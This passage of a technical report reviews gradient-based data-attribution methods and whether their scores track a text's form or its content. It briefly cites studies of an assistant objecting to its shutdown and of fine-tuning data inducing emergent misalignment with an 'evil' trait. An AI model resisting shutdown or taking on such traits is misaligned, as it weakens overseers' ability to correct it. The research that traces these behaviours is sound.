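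Subtraction also increases relative error. If two scores near 6 each have an independent error of about 1, their difference has an error of about 1.4, while B's margin over A in the example is 2. The true effects of single tokens are tiny, so the error may well exceed the margin.

### TrackStar's normalization and task-specific Hessian

TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method for pretraining data, reduces the weight of common directions rather than subtracting them. For each text, it computes the loss gradient for all parameters except the token embeddings. It divides each entry by that parameter's typical gradient size, as estimated during training by the optimizer, which sets the update steps. Random projection then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers. Finally, TrackStar applies a curvature correction and scales the result to length one. The score is the dot product of the results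 for the training text and the question, which equals the cosine similarity between their corrected gradients.

The curvature correction comes from the gradients themselves. A direction along which many texts have large gradients counts as highly curved, and TrackStar shrinks it. Fitting this correction on the training text alone was not enough, because the top results still tended to imitate the template of the questions. The questions were prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and sentences of that shape are presumably too rare on the web for the correction to discount them much. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed in a second matrix, fitted on the questions:

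*R* = λ*R*_eval + (1 − λ)*R*_train.

Suppose a question's gradient is 5 along the template direction and 2 along the direction of its own fact. One training passage shares only the template, and another states only the fact. If the training text has curvature 1 in both directions, the template passage has a cosine of 0.93 with the question and the fact passage has 0.37. Now suppose every question has a gradient of 5 along the template direction, so the average square is 25, and hardly any other question involves this fact. With λ = 0.5, the curvature becomes 13 for the template and about 0.5 for the fact. The template passage's cosine falls to 0.44, and the fact passage's rises to 0.90.

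Chang and colleagues chose λ so that the mixture shrinks roughly the 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 directions. They used a λ of 0.90 for Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for their full web corpus, whose longer passages have larger gradients. They did not use the question matrix alone, because it would give far too much weight to directions that are rare among the questions.

They measured the gain from each correction on 5,415 factual questions, with an 8-billion-parameter pretrained model. One measure was whether the top results state the fact. It averages the reciprocal of the rank of the first text that does, so first place counts 1 and second place counts 0.5. For the other, they gave the finished model one extra training step on each of the top ten results separately and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. These are their results for Wikipedia sentences:

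| Scoring rule | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Cosine with optimizer and curvature corrections | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| The same with the task-specific matrix (TrackStar) | 0.365 | 0.90% |

In the web corpus of 365 million passages, scaling to length one mattered even more. It raised the reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252 and the probability increase from 0.04 to 1.95 percent. Adding the mixed curvature matrix raised these to 0.338 and 2.11 percent.

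The gains in probability are a little surprising. In the two-direction example, replacing A with B makes the ranking more specific but reduces the effect on the benchmark. Chang and colleagues expected a similar tradeoff, because their corrections favour texts that change the loss on the question without changing the overall loss very much. Instead, the texts ranked highest after correction had larger effects on the answer, which they interpret as a reduction in noise. So many of the passages at the top of the uncorrected ranking had scores that were too high even as estimates of their effect on loss, unlike function word A, whose score correctly estimates a real but general benefit. Part of the reason may be that Adafactor, the optimizer in these experiments, limits the size of a step, so a passage with a very large gradient doesn't change the model in proportion to its score.

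The experiment shows that the corrections improve the ranking, but not that the effects are specific, because it did not test whether the top-ranked texts also affected the model's answers to other questions. It also scored sentences and passages rather than single tokens. Scaling may help less with tokens, because some of its benefit comes from keeping long texts from dominating the ranking. It should still help, because a token's gradient can be unusually large when the model assigns the token a very low probability, as with a garbled string.

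Other researchers scale gradients for much the same reason. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical generalization to training sentences, divides each score by the size of the training gradient so that sentences with large gradients do not dominate. *LESS*, a method for selecting instruction-tuning examples, uses cosine similarity so that long answers are not selected merely because their gradients are large. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains this choice, then tests how much answer format affects which examples *LESS* selects.

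But the length of a token's gradient also reflects how much the model would learn from it. A token with the gradient (0.03, 0.01) points in the same direction as the benchmark gradient, so it has the highest possible cosine, 1. Its dot product is only 0.1, compared with 6 for A and 3.5 for B. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy for a trained model to predict and so have small gradients. Ranking by cosine could therefore fill the top of the list with tokens that teach the model almost nothing.

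Sindlinger and colleagues found a related distortion when they scored sentences for small models pretrained on Wikipedia. Of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact, an average of 22 percent were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments mentioned an entity from the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling, because a single name makes up a large share of a very short sentence's gradient.

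Scaling can also undo part of the curvature correction. In the two-direction example, the correction shrinks A's gradient to a third of its length, and scaling then stretches it back to length one. A ends up with a cosine of 0.71 and B with 0.76, so B still scores higher, but only slightly.

A more serious drawback of the task-specific matrix is that it can discount part of the capability being studied. Questions about unrelated facts share mostly their template, which makes sense to discount. The questions in a medical benchmark also share a good deal of medicine, such as the names of common diseases and the idea that drugs have side effects. A matrix fitted on them would discount this broad knowledge along with the exam layout. The benchmark's average gradient would lose the most, because it consists largely of what the questions share.

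Chang and colleagues point to a way around this, noting that any set of examples can define what is less relevant, not only the evaluation questions. Fitting the matrix on law exams with the same layout would discount the layout and leave most of the medical content. This resembles subtracting a control benchmark, but it can discount many directions at once, while the average gradient of the law exam gives only one. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing what to discount is somewhat subjective. They left the task-specific matrix out for the other tasks on which they released results, including arithmetic and commonsense reasoning.

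### Scoring the right answer against a wrong one

The wrong answers in a multiple-choice benchmark can serve as controls for each question. Suppose the question is which disease doctors mainly treat with metformin, and the loss on the right answer, "type 2 diabetes", has the gradient (3, 1). The loss on "asthma" might have the gradient (3, −0.5), with the same first component because both answers are English names of diseases in the same position. Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (0, 1.5). A scores 0 against this difference, and B scores 3.

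Anything that raises the probability of both answers cancels out, including some medical knowledge. If the model learns from a token that metformin is a drug and that drugs treat diseases, both asthma and diabetes become more likely answers. The score therefore depends on which wrong answers the exam writers chose. If the wrong answer were "type 1 diabetes", a token would get little credit for connecting metformin with diabetes and much more for connecting it with the right type.

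Sindlinger and colleagues scored pretraining sentences against pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. They found that this kind of contrast was essential for two grammatical phenomena but mattered little for two others and for facts. Chang and colleagues tried a different margin, the log-odds of the right token, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and got a mean reciprocal rank of 0.293, compared with 0.295 for the ordinary loss. We should expect similar results because, at a single token, the log-odds and the loss both depend only on the probability *p*, so their gradients lie along the same line and contain general and specific parts in the same proportion. Contrasting the right answer with a particular wrong one, however, changes the gradient's direction.

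### Scoring a concept instead of an answer

The gradient of an answer's loss reflects every word of that answer, including words unrelated to the behaviour under study. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a direction inside the model. The activation at a given layer is a list of numbers, and researchers have found that some directions in the space of these lists correspond to recognizable traits or topics. Such a direction can be a linear probe, fitted to distinguish texts with the trait from texts without it, or it can come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active on any given text.

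Write *v* for the direction, *a*(*x*) for the activation on a test input *x*, and *c* = *v* · *a*(*x*) for the strength of the concept. Concept Influence uses the gradient of *c* where an ordinary influence function uses the gradient of the loss. Someone looking for training text that strengthens the concept wants *c* to rise, so with the sign convention used so far, the score is

−∇*c* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*.

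If *v* captured nothing but medicine, this would amount to replacing the benchmark gradient (3, 1) with (0, 1), and A would score zero.

The wording of the test input still affects the scores. A token score in a linear layer combines two similarities, one between activations and one between output gradients, and choosing a concept changes only the second. The test input's activations stay the same, so a training token can still score higher because its wording or syntax resembles the prompt's. Kowal and colleagues make a similar point in their derivation, where the test input drops out of the gradient at the concept's own layer but remains in the term that links this layer to the parameters.

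Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on fine-tuning examples, mainly with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each of four datasets, half the examples were harmless and the other half had one narrow flaw, which was extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistaken arithmetic. Fine-tuning on such data can make a model behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They scored the examples for their contribution to an "evil" trait, removed the highest-scoring ones, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the answers. On all four datasets, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the trait more than removing those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest.

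One test question was how to get revenge, and the model's violent answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by sparse-autoencoder features, ordinary influence functions pointed to features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence pointed to features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of the influence of these features came from the bad half of the data.

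According to FAR.AI's summary of its paper *Concept Influence*, fine-tuning on the full insecure-code dataset produced models with an evil score of roughly 1 percent, whereas fine-tuning on only a subset with high attribution scores produced around 10 percent. Several attribution methods could find such subsets, so this result supports attribution in general more than it supports the use of concepts.

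The comparison with influence functions is somewhat uneven. Concept Influence starts with a direction for "evil", and the language model then rates how evil the answers are, whereas an influence function starts only from particular answers, without a description of the trait. It is useful to know that such a description helps. But the misalignment experiments measured only how strongly the models showed bad traits, not whether removing the data left unrelated abilities intact.

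Kowal and colleagues also measured instruction following when they tested on OpenAssistant, a real set of conversations for fine-tuning. Training on all of it raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then fine-tuned on only the examples that each method ranked safest. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small subsets, though within the error bars, and better once the subset exceeded 10 percent of the data. The best result came from a simple filter that ranks each example by how strongly it activates the concept direction. With 5 percent of the data, it matched the instruction-following score from full training, and the evil score was 0.8.

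This filter is a simplified form of Concept Influence. The first simplification replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which drops the curvature correction. The second leaves out how the test input and the training text affect the parameters, so that only the dot product of *v* with the gradient of the training loss at the concept's layer remains. Kowal and colleagues show that this is roughly proportional to the difference between the activation on the training answer and the activation on the model's own answer. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the filter. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, but it sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, where the training text looks nothing like the behaviour it causes. The filter classifies text by content and no longer estimates the effect of training on it. Its success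 on OpenAssistant suggests that content was most of what mattered, at least for harmful conversations.

Concept Influence seems harder to apply to a capability such as medicine than to a trait such as cruelty. Cruelty may correspond to a single direction that makes answers crueller when it is stronger. A direction for medicine would more likely indicate that the text is about medicine, and a model can represent that topic without being able to answer what metformin treats. Training text that strengthens this direction may therefore make the model more likely to discuss medicine without changing its benchmark loss. Training on a token that supplies a medical fact could also lower that loss without strengthening the direction. The method could score individual tokens by taking the training loss one token at a time, but the results so far concern whole fine-tuning examples.

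### Do knowledge tokens and structural tokens have separate gradients?

All these corrections would be easier if the general and specific components came from different tokens. Wu and Zhou (2026) assume that they do in *Unlearning What Matters*, which is about adjusting a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Most unlearning methods change the model's predictions at every token of the text it should forget, but Wu and Zhou change them only at the tokens that seem to depend on that knowledge.

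To find these tokens, they hide all the nouns in a question and measure how much the model's log-probability for each token of the answer changes, which doesn't require comparing gradients. They then score each token, giving this change a weight of 70 percent and the model's uncertainty at that token a weight of 30 percent, and select the top 20 percent. In the metformin example, hiding the drug's name should sharply change the probability of "type" but not that of "diabetes" after "type 2", so the method would correctly select "type".

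In the theory behind the method, the model loses the targeted knowledge along a set of directions called the unlearning subspace. Wu and Zhou define knowledge tokens as those whose expected gradient lies entirely inside this subspace, and assume that every other token's expected gradient is at right angles to it. In the two-direction example, every fact token would have a gradient like (0, 2) and every function word one like (2, 0). B's gradient of (0.5, 2) would break this rule because it has a component in both directions.

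Real fact tokens probably resemble B. Learning to predict "type" raises the probability of that word and lowers the probability of every other word, including "the" and "for", so at least part of the gradient for "type" concerns common words. Fact tokens and function words also pass through the same layers, and their gradients are at right angles only if the products of similarities in those layers are zero or cancel out. Wu and Zhou say their assumption captures an empirical observation, but they do not measure the angle between the two kinds of gradient.

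From this assumption, they argue that selecting tokens improves the signal-to-noise ratio, where signal is the squared length of the update inside the unlearning subspace and noise is its squared length outside. Tokens that don't carry the knowledge contribute nothing to the signal on average, so dropping them removes their noise without changing the expected signal. If 4 of 20 tokens carry the knowledge, the ratio should improve by a factor of about 5. The argument also requires that the selection include every knowledge token and that most of the noise come from the other tokens. Its final step divides an upper bound on one noise level by an upper bound on another, which does not strictly establish how the actual noise levels compare.

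So the proof assumes the separation and cannot be evidence for it. The proposition linking the masking score to the gradients has the same problem. It states that tokens whose predictions depend more on the hidden nouns have larger gradients inside the unlearning subspace, but the supporting sketch relies on the original assumption that the gradients of structural tokens mainly update syntax.

A slight departure from the assumption can have a large effect because there are so many structural tokens. Suppose a function word's gradient is (2, 0.3) instead of (2, 0). Ten such words contribute 3 units along the specific direction, more than the 2 that come from B. Keeping only B would remove nearly all of the general part of the update, but it would also discard 60 percent of the specific signal. A researcher who classified tokens this way would attribute the capability to B and overlook the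 larger contribution of the function words.

The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Wu and Zhou fine-tuned models on question-and-answer pairs about invented authors and then made them forget 10 percent of the pairs. They measured how much of the text a 7-billion-parameter Llama model could still reproduce after the simplest unlearning method. Restricting the update to the selected tokens lowered this measure from 0.16 to 0.07 for the text to be forgotten and raised it from 0.42 to 0.63 for the text to be kept. Gains were smaller and less consistent when they tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from ordinary chat models.

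Changing the model at fewer tokens could alone explain why it kept more of the other text, but not why it also forgot more of the target, so the selected tokens do seem to be a good place to intervene. Wu and Zhou varied the share of tokens and the weight of uncertainty but did not compare their selection with a random 20 percent, so it is less clear how much of the gain depends on choosing the right tokens. Their results also come from adjusting a finished model. Masking the same tokens during pretraining could have a much weaker effect, since the same facts would still appear in other sentences.

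## Do the scores follow the form of a text or its content?

Researchers designed the corrections above because they suspected that high scores partly reflect format and common language. They can check this without retraining a model by comparing the scores with the form and content of the texts. This is difficult because form and content usually go together. For example, benchmarks of factual knowledge tend to be multiple-choice exams, so much the same training text would score highly whether the scores follow the exam layout or the knowledge.

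### The same questions in seven answer formats

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues at KAIST separated form from content by putting the same questions into different answer formats. The questions came from five benchmarks, which test trivia, reading comprehension, school arithmetic, science and predicting the output of code. They put each benchmark into seven formats, which gave them 35 datasets. The formats fall into three classes: binary judgement (true or false, yes or no), choice among four options (labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4), and JSON, a notation that computer programs read.

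For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They left out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, so that two datasets would not look alike just because both had "B" as an answer. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity over every pair of examples, one from each dataset. When the answers are letters, each is little more than one token, so the result is close to a comparison of token gradients.

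The gradient of a single example is noisy, which lowers the average cosine between any two datasets. To correct for this, they divided the average cosine between the two datasets by √(*c*₁*c*₂), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the average cosines between different examples within each dataset. For example, if *c*₁ is 0.04, *c*₂ is 0.09, and the average cosine between the datasets is 0.024, the corrected cosine is 0.024/0.06 = 0.4. The formula assumes that each gradient consists of a direction common to the whole dataset plus independent noise.

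The gradients of datasets from different benchmarks had a corrected cosine near 0.4 when their formats belonged to the same class, but two versions of the same benchmark in different format classes had a cosine near 0. The 280 pairs that shared neither benchmark nor class averaged −0.001 and never exceeded 0.03. These results are averages over eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues found the same ordering at ten points in the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and again after each stage of its later training. So the gradient of a multiple-choice medical exam is probably more similar to that of a multiple-choice law exam than to that of the same medical questions in true-or-false form.

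The gradients may still reflect content. Suppose a dataset's average gradient has length 1 and consists of three unrelated parts, one that depends only on the format, one that depends only on the benchmark, and one that depends on the combination of the two. The cosine between datasets with the same format is then the squared length of the format part, 0.4. The cosine between two formats of one benchmark is the squared length of the benchmark part, about 0. The remaining 0.6 is the squared length of the combination part, which could include whatever helps a model choose the right letter in arithmetic but not in science. On this reading, the gradients distinguish arithmetic from science, but no shared part identifies arithmetic in every format.

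We also can't learn much about single facts from this experiment. Comparing 64 examples from each of two versions of a benchmark gives 4,096 pairs, and at most 64 of these match a question with its own rewritten version. Two versions of our metformin question could therefore have quite similar gradients without changing the average much.

The texts were also short answers to English questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, and Kim and colleagues limit their claim to such examples. They compared plain gradients, without a curvature correction. Most pretraining tokens are in running text, which has no answer format. Format probably still affects their scores through the benchmark, because the gradient of a multiple-choice benchmark will partly reflect the multiple-choice format whatever text it is compared with.

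### What LESS selects

LESS, the method for selecting instruction-tuning examples, shows a practical effect of this preference for format. It compares the gradient of each candidate example with the gradients of a few examples from a target benchmark, at several checkpoints, and keeps the 5 percent of candidates with the highest combined similarity. Xia and colleagues, who developed LESS, argued that it "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples of the reasoning that the target requires.

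They released the selections that LESS made from a pool of 270,679 examples for three targets. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and TydiQA consists of questions in many languages with short answers. The pool contained no data from any of them. Kim and colleagues sorted the selected examples by answer format with a simple set of rules, which agreed with their own labels on 27 of 30 examples. In every case, the target's own format was over-represented. The last column multiplies the two before it:

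| Target | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Over-representation | Share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | about 3% |
| BBH | Chain of thought (written-out steps) | 3.2% | 2.4 times | about 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | about 48% |

Letter answers were the most over-represented type among the examples selected for MMLU, but they made up only about 3 percent of the selection. Long free-form answers fell from 68 percent of the pool to about 14 percent of the selection. The remaining examples, roughly four fifths, must have been short answers, yes-or-no answers and chains of thought. The MMLU selection therefore looks more like the pool with most of its long answers removed than like a set of multiple-choice exams.

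This is weaker evidence than the experiment with 35 datasets, because nobody varied format and content separately in the pool. The pool's letter-answer examples are presumably exam questions, which resemble MMLU in subject as well as layout. The over-representation for BBH also depends on how examples are labelled. It drops from 2.4 to 1.7 times if every example from the pool's chain-of-thought collection counts as chain of thought.

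Selecting examples entirely by format could still be a good choice. Kim and colleagues concede that examples in the right format often raise benchmark scores, and dispute only why LESS works. A model that tends to answer exam questions with a paragraph will gain from learning to answer with a letter, even if it learns no new facts.

### Wording in small models, themes in large ones

The evidence for content comes mostly from pretraining text, scored against longer responses. Grosse and colleagues scored 512-token sequences for models of four sizes, and their paper can support either view, depending on which model one looks at. For their smallest and largest models, they show passages such as these among the most influential:

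| Model's output | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant objects to a shutdown | News about a government with no right to "continue existing" | A novel in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew |
| A joke biography of Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | Satire about local politics |
| A word problem about selling clips | A court case about clips on an elevator | A worked example about averages |
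| A binary search with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search written in Java |

The pattern also held across larger sets of passages. For the joke biography, all of the smallest model's top 50 sequences shared keywords with the response but had no deeper connection to it. The largest model's top 50 included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures.

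Simple facts were an exception. When the model completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", the top passages for both model sizes contained that phrase and stated the fact. But a passage that states a fact nearly always shares words with the prompt, so this kind of match can't show whether the score depended on the wording or the fact.

The comparison includes the two intermediate models, with 6.4 and 22 billion parameters, only in a translation test. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two responses, translated the prompts and responses into Korean and Turkish, and scored the English sequences again. In the 810-million-parameter model, the sequences had almost no influence on the translations. Their influence grew with model size and was strongest at 52 billion parameters. This is the best evidence in the paper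 for influence through content, because translation changes nearly every token but preserves the meaning.

It also suggests that the near-zero cosines found at KAIST do not occur with all text. One likely reason is that the responses differ in length. The loss on a paragraph about not wanting to be shut down covers many predictions that depend on its theme, while the loss on a letter answer covers little more than the choice of letter. Another difference is that Grosse and colleagues corrected for curvature and Kim and colleagues did not.

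Grosse and colleagues usually left passages out of their lists of top passages when a few tokens accounted for nearly all of the influence, because such passages often looked irrelevant. Their rule divides the square root of the sum of a passage's squared token scores by the sum of their absolute values, and excludes the passage if the result is above two thirds. The ratio is 1 when one token has all the influence, 0.71 when two tokens share it equally, and 0.58 when three do. The rule therefore removed passages in which one or two tokens received nearly all the credit, so the lists may well be missing some of the highest token scores in the corpus. Grosse and colleagues could not say whether these are errors or real effects.

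Even in larger models, influence depended on word order. A passage had much influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response, and reversing the order reduced its influence to nearly zero. So a page that reads "For type 2 diabetes, doctors usually start with metformin" should have little influence when a model has to name the disease given the drug. That low score may be correct, even though the page states the same fact and the score seems not to reflect it. Training on the page teaches the model to predict the drug from the disease, but the question requires it to predict the disease from the drug.

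### Shared procedures or shared layout?

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for content more general than individual facts. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining passages of 512 tokens for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Half of the 80 questions for each model asked for facts, and the other half required a simple calculation, which the model wrote out step by step. Both models had to find the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations.

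Ruis and colleagues measured how strongly the 5 million scores for each question correlated with the scores for every other question. Between different factual questions, the average correlation was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger. Between slope questions in the smaller model, it was 0.32, although each question had different numbers. They conclude that the top passages for slope questions contribute a procedure. Many of these passages contain one, such as a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. Documents that explain the slope calculation in mathematics or code appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. For factual questions, the top passages more often contained the answer.

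The correlations are harder to interpret than the documents. If two questions have nearly the same gradient, every passage gets nearly the same score for both, whatever it contains. The correlation therefore measures how similar the model's gradients are for the two questions and their answers, much as the cosines from KAIST do. Two slope answers follow similar procedures, but they usually have similar layouts too.

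Ruis and colleagues used control questions to separate these. One control gives the slope of a line as −22 and then asks for the slope, so it resembles a slope question but requires no calculation. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the slope questions. Some controls came closer, so for each task Ruis and colleagues took the highest correlation with any question outside the task that required no reasoning. They then counted how many of the 190 pairs within the task exceeded it:

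| Task | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |

They accept that superficial similarities mainly explain the correlations for linear equations. The top passages fit this explanation. When they had another language model label the passages, it applied the label for unsolved linear equations 13,434 times and the label for solving an equation for a variable only 2,415 times.

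Layout also had a visible effect on the scores for slope questions. In the larger model, the scores for two answers that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. In the smaller model, the scores for two answers with the same result but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. The highest correlation between any two factual questions, 0.63, was between one about the chemical symbol for gold and one about the larva of a housefly. Both answers are short and put the key word in quotation marks, but they have nothing else in common.

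The controls also imitate only the wording of the questions, but the scores come from the loss on the answers. The answer to the −22 question mostly repeats the number, without the lines in which a real solution substitutes the points into the formula. Its low correlation with real slope answers could come from the missing procedure or from the missing lines. A better control would keep those lines but remove the need to calculate, for example by supplying every intermediate result in the question.

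Ruis and colleagues also found much more code among the top passages for reasoning questions than in the pretraining data as a whole. But code was just as over-represented among the passages that most lowered the probability of the answers, and it was still common among the top passages for the controls. So code seems to strongly raise or lower the probability of answers that look mathematical, whether or not they require reasoning.

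### Influence and shared words

If scores mainly followed wording, a simple word search should find the same documents with far less compute. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, tested this on 100,000 web documents and 100 prompts, which six small models completed. They ranked the documents by EK-FAC influence and again by BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, without using the model. For OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the two rankings shared 11 percent of their top 100 documents. Unrelated rankings would share about 0.1 percent, so shared words clearly matter, but most of the 100 most influential documents were not in BM25's top 100.

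BM25 mostly measures shared topic, because it gives rare words much more weight than common ones. In a collection of 100,000 documents, a word found in 90,000 of them gets a weight of about 0.1, while one found in ten gets about 9.2. Sharing "metformin" with the query therefore raises a document's rank far more than sharing "for", which adds almost nothing. Curvature correction has a similar effect when it discounts directions common to most text. This may explain why the plain gradient dot product shared only 1 percent of its top 100 with BM25, compared with 11 percent after the correction. If so, the greater overlap doesn't show that the scores follow grammar.

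The agreement was also lopsided. Anders and colleagues tested how well each method could tell the other's top 100 documents from random ones. Influence scores ranked a top BM25 document above a random one 83 percent of the time. BM25 ranked a top influence document above a random one only 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. So most documents that shared distinctive words with the query had fairly high influence scores, but many influential documents shared few such words. Some of these may be related to the query by theme, and others may be noise. Some may even harm the model's answer, because Anders and colleagues ranked documents by absolute influence.

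The results varied with the prompt. For "Renewable energy sources include", the top three documents on the two lists matched closely. For "If you look closely, you will notice", the two sets did not resemble each other, probably because that prompt contains no rare words for BM25 to match. For a prompt about opening a locked door, the document that BM25 ranked third was about Scrum, a method of managing software projects, and influence ranked it 9,772nd.

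Anders and colleagues also split the scores into contributions from single tokens, but published these only as highlighted words in example documents. They did not count how many of the highlighted tokens were topic words, function words or punctuation. The study therefore supports a claim about documents, but its token scores are only illustrations.

### Why correlation leaves the cause open

Suppose the thousand passages with the highest scores for a medical exam are all multiple-choice questions about medicine. The model may have learned the exam layout from these passages and medicine from textbooks, or medicine from these passages and the layout from law exams. The scores correlate with both form and content in either case, so an experimenter would have to change one, keep the other, and train again to tell which the model learned from the passages. Kim and colleagues made such a change,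 but they measured how similar the gradients were, not what a model learned.

A high-scoring passage with the right content isn't necessarily the source of the capability either. The JavaScript function does calculate a slope, but it may be redundant, like another page about metformin.

Another reason for caution is that the two Cohere models' scores were almost uncorrelated, although both models trained on the same data. Across the 36 questions that Ruis and colleagues put to both models, the correlation between their scores for the same question averaged 0.02. It was only 0.19 even for the question about the capital of Belgium, which the models answered identically. A passage has the same form and content whichever model trains on it, so the correlations should be much higher if both models' scores mainly followed the same feature of the text. The larger model may depend more on themes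 and the smaller one on wording, as Grosse and colleagues' results would suggest, but noise could also produce such low correlations.

A document can score highly for a model that never trained on it, because the formula uses only the text and the finished model. Anders and colleagues scored the same sample of web documents for all six models, which have different developers and training data. If one of those documents was missing from a model's training data, it cannot have caused anything the model does, however closely its form and content match the answer.

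## What happens when high-scoring data are removed and the model is retrained?

The direct way to check an attribution score is to remove the high-scoring text, retrain the model and measure what changed. Losing any text can make a model worse, so the experimenter should also train a model with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed instead. Telling a specific effect from a general one also requires measuring other abilities, and few experiments do all of this.

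### Repetitive text and attention heads

One clear success concerns the induction head, a component inside the model, rather than a benchmark. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions, and an induction head is one that continues repeated patterns. If "metformin tablets" appeared earlier in a text and "metformin" appears again, the head raises the probability of "tablets". Many researchers think these heads underlie in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better.

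Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, scored pretraining sequences for their effect on a single head instead of on the benchmark loss. They measured how strongly the head promotes the right token in random repeated sequences, and computed the gradients and the EK-FAC curvature over that head's parameters alone. They retrained four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and masked the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences so that the model learned nothing from them. In the smallest model, they masked 100,000 of the 1,024,000 sequences between training steps 1,000 and 1,999, when its induction head forms, which is about 10 percent of that stretch of pretraining, not of the whole corpus.

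Masking the high-scoring sequences delayed or weakened the head, while masking the same number of random sequences had almost no effect. Duplicating the high-scoring sequences made the head form sooner. The same was true of heads that attend to the previous token.

The highest-scoring sequences were extremely repetitive. They included XML files, LaTeX, computer code, database rows and a page that repeats the string "Aczg". Retraining showed that the model did learn from these sequences, though someone checking the list by eye would probably have mistaken much of it for scoring errors.

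Chen and colleagues also tested whether the form of this text was enough to improve induction. They had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 sequences and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding the new text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16 percent compared with ordinary training. Since the generated text kept the patterns but replaced the content, the patterns must account for much of the improvement. Simple repetition doesn't fully explain it, because text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and a similar mix of sources, helped less than the high-scoring sequences.

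Sequences that scored high for one induction head scored about ten times lower for most heads of other kinds, and masking or duplicating them changed the other induction heads as well. In-context learning got worse when the heads were weaker. Chen and colleagues checked general language modelling and factual recall only for the models with added text, where they found no harm, so we don't know how masking affected either. An induction head is useful for any text that repeats itself, whatever its subject. The experiment shows that gradient-based scores can find text with a real effect on pretraining, but this effect is general.

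The effect was also temporary. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the high-scoring sequences, so comparing only the finished models would have shown almost no effect. The heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95 percent of the sequences in the critical period. They conclude that nearly all text contributes a little to these heads and that high-scoring text mainly speeds up the process.

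### Masking or penalising toxic tokens

The experiment closest to this report's question is about toxic language. In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues scored individual tokens of pretraining text, changed how the model trained on those tokens, and measured both toxicity and general language modelling. They trained models with 160 million to about a billion parameters for four passes over a billion tokens of web text.

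In the experiment described earlier, Coalson and colleagues first used ordinary influence scores for whole documents. Dropping the top-scoring half cut toxicity by a third and worsened perplexity by 21 percent. Dropping up to 10 percent of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10 percent. They compared these models with one trained on all the text rather than one trained on a random half, so part of the damage to perplexity may come from training on less text.

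Their explanation for the poor result is that high-scoring documents are full of common, harmless tokens such as "the" and punctuation. To discount these, they subtracted a control. In the notation used here, their token score is

(∇*f*_toxic − ∇*f*_safe) · *H*⁻¹∇*L*,

where *f*_toxic is the average loss on about 20,000 toxic continuations of prompts, *f*_safe is the average loss on about 64,000 harmless ones, and *L* is the loss at one training token. As with a control exam, a word such as "the" that helps equally with both kinds of text scores zero, while an insult should keep most of its score. The score uses the whole gradient of the token's loss, so the matching experiment is to mask that loss.

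Simply taking the top-scoring tokens didn't work well, so Coalson and colleagues added a selection procedure:

1. They marked every token in the top 1 percent of scores.
2. For each document, they counted the marked tokens and added up their scores. They rescaled both numbers to run from 0 to 1 and ranked documents by the harmonic mean of the two.
3. They went down this ranking and selected each marked token along with one neighbour on either side, until they had 20 million tokens, or 2 percent of the corpus.

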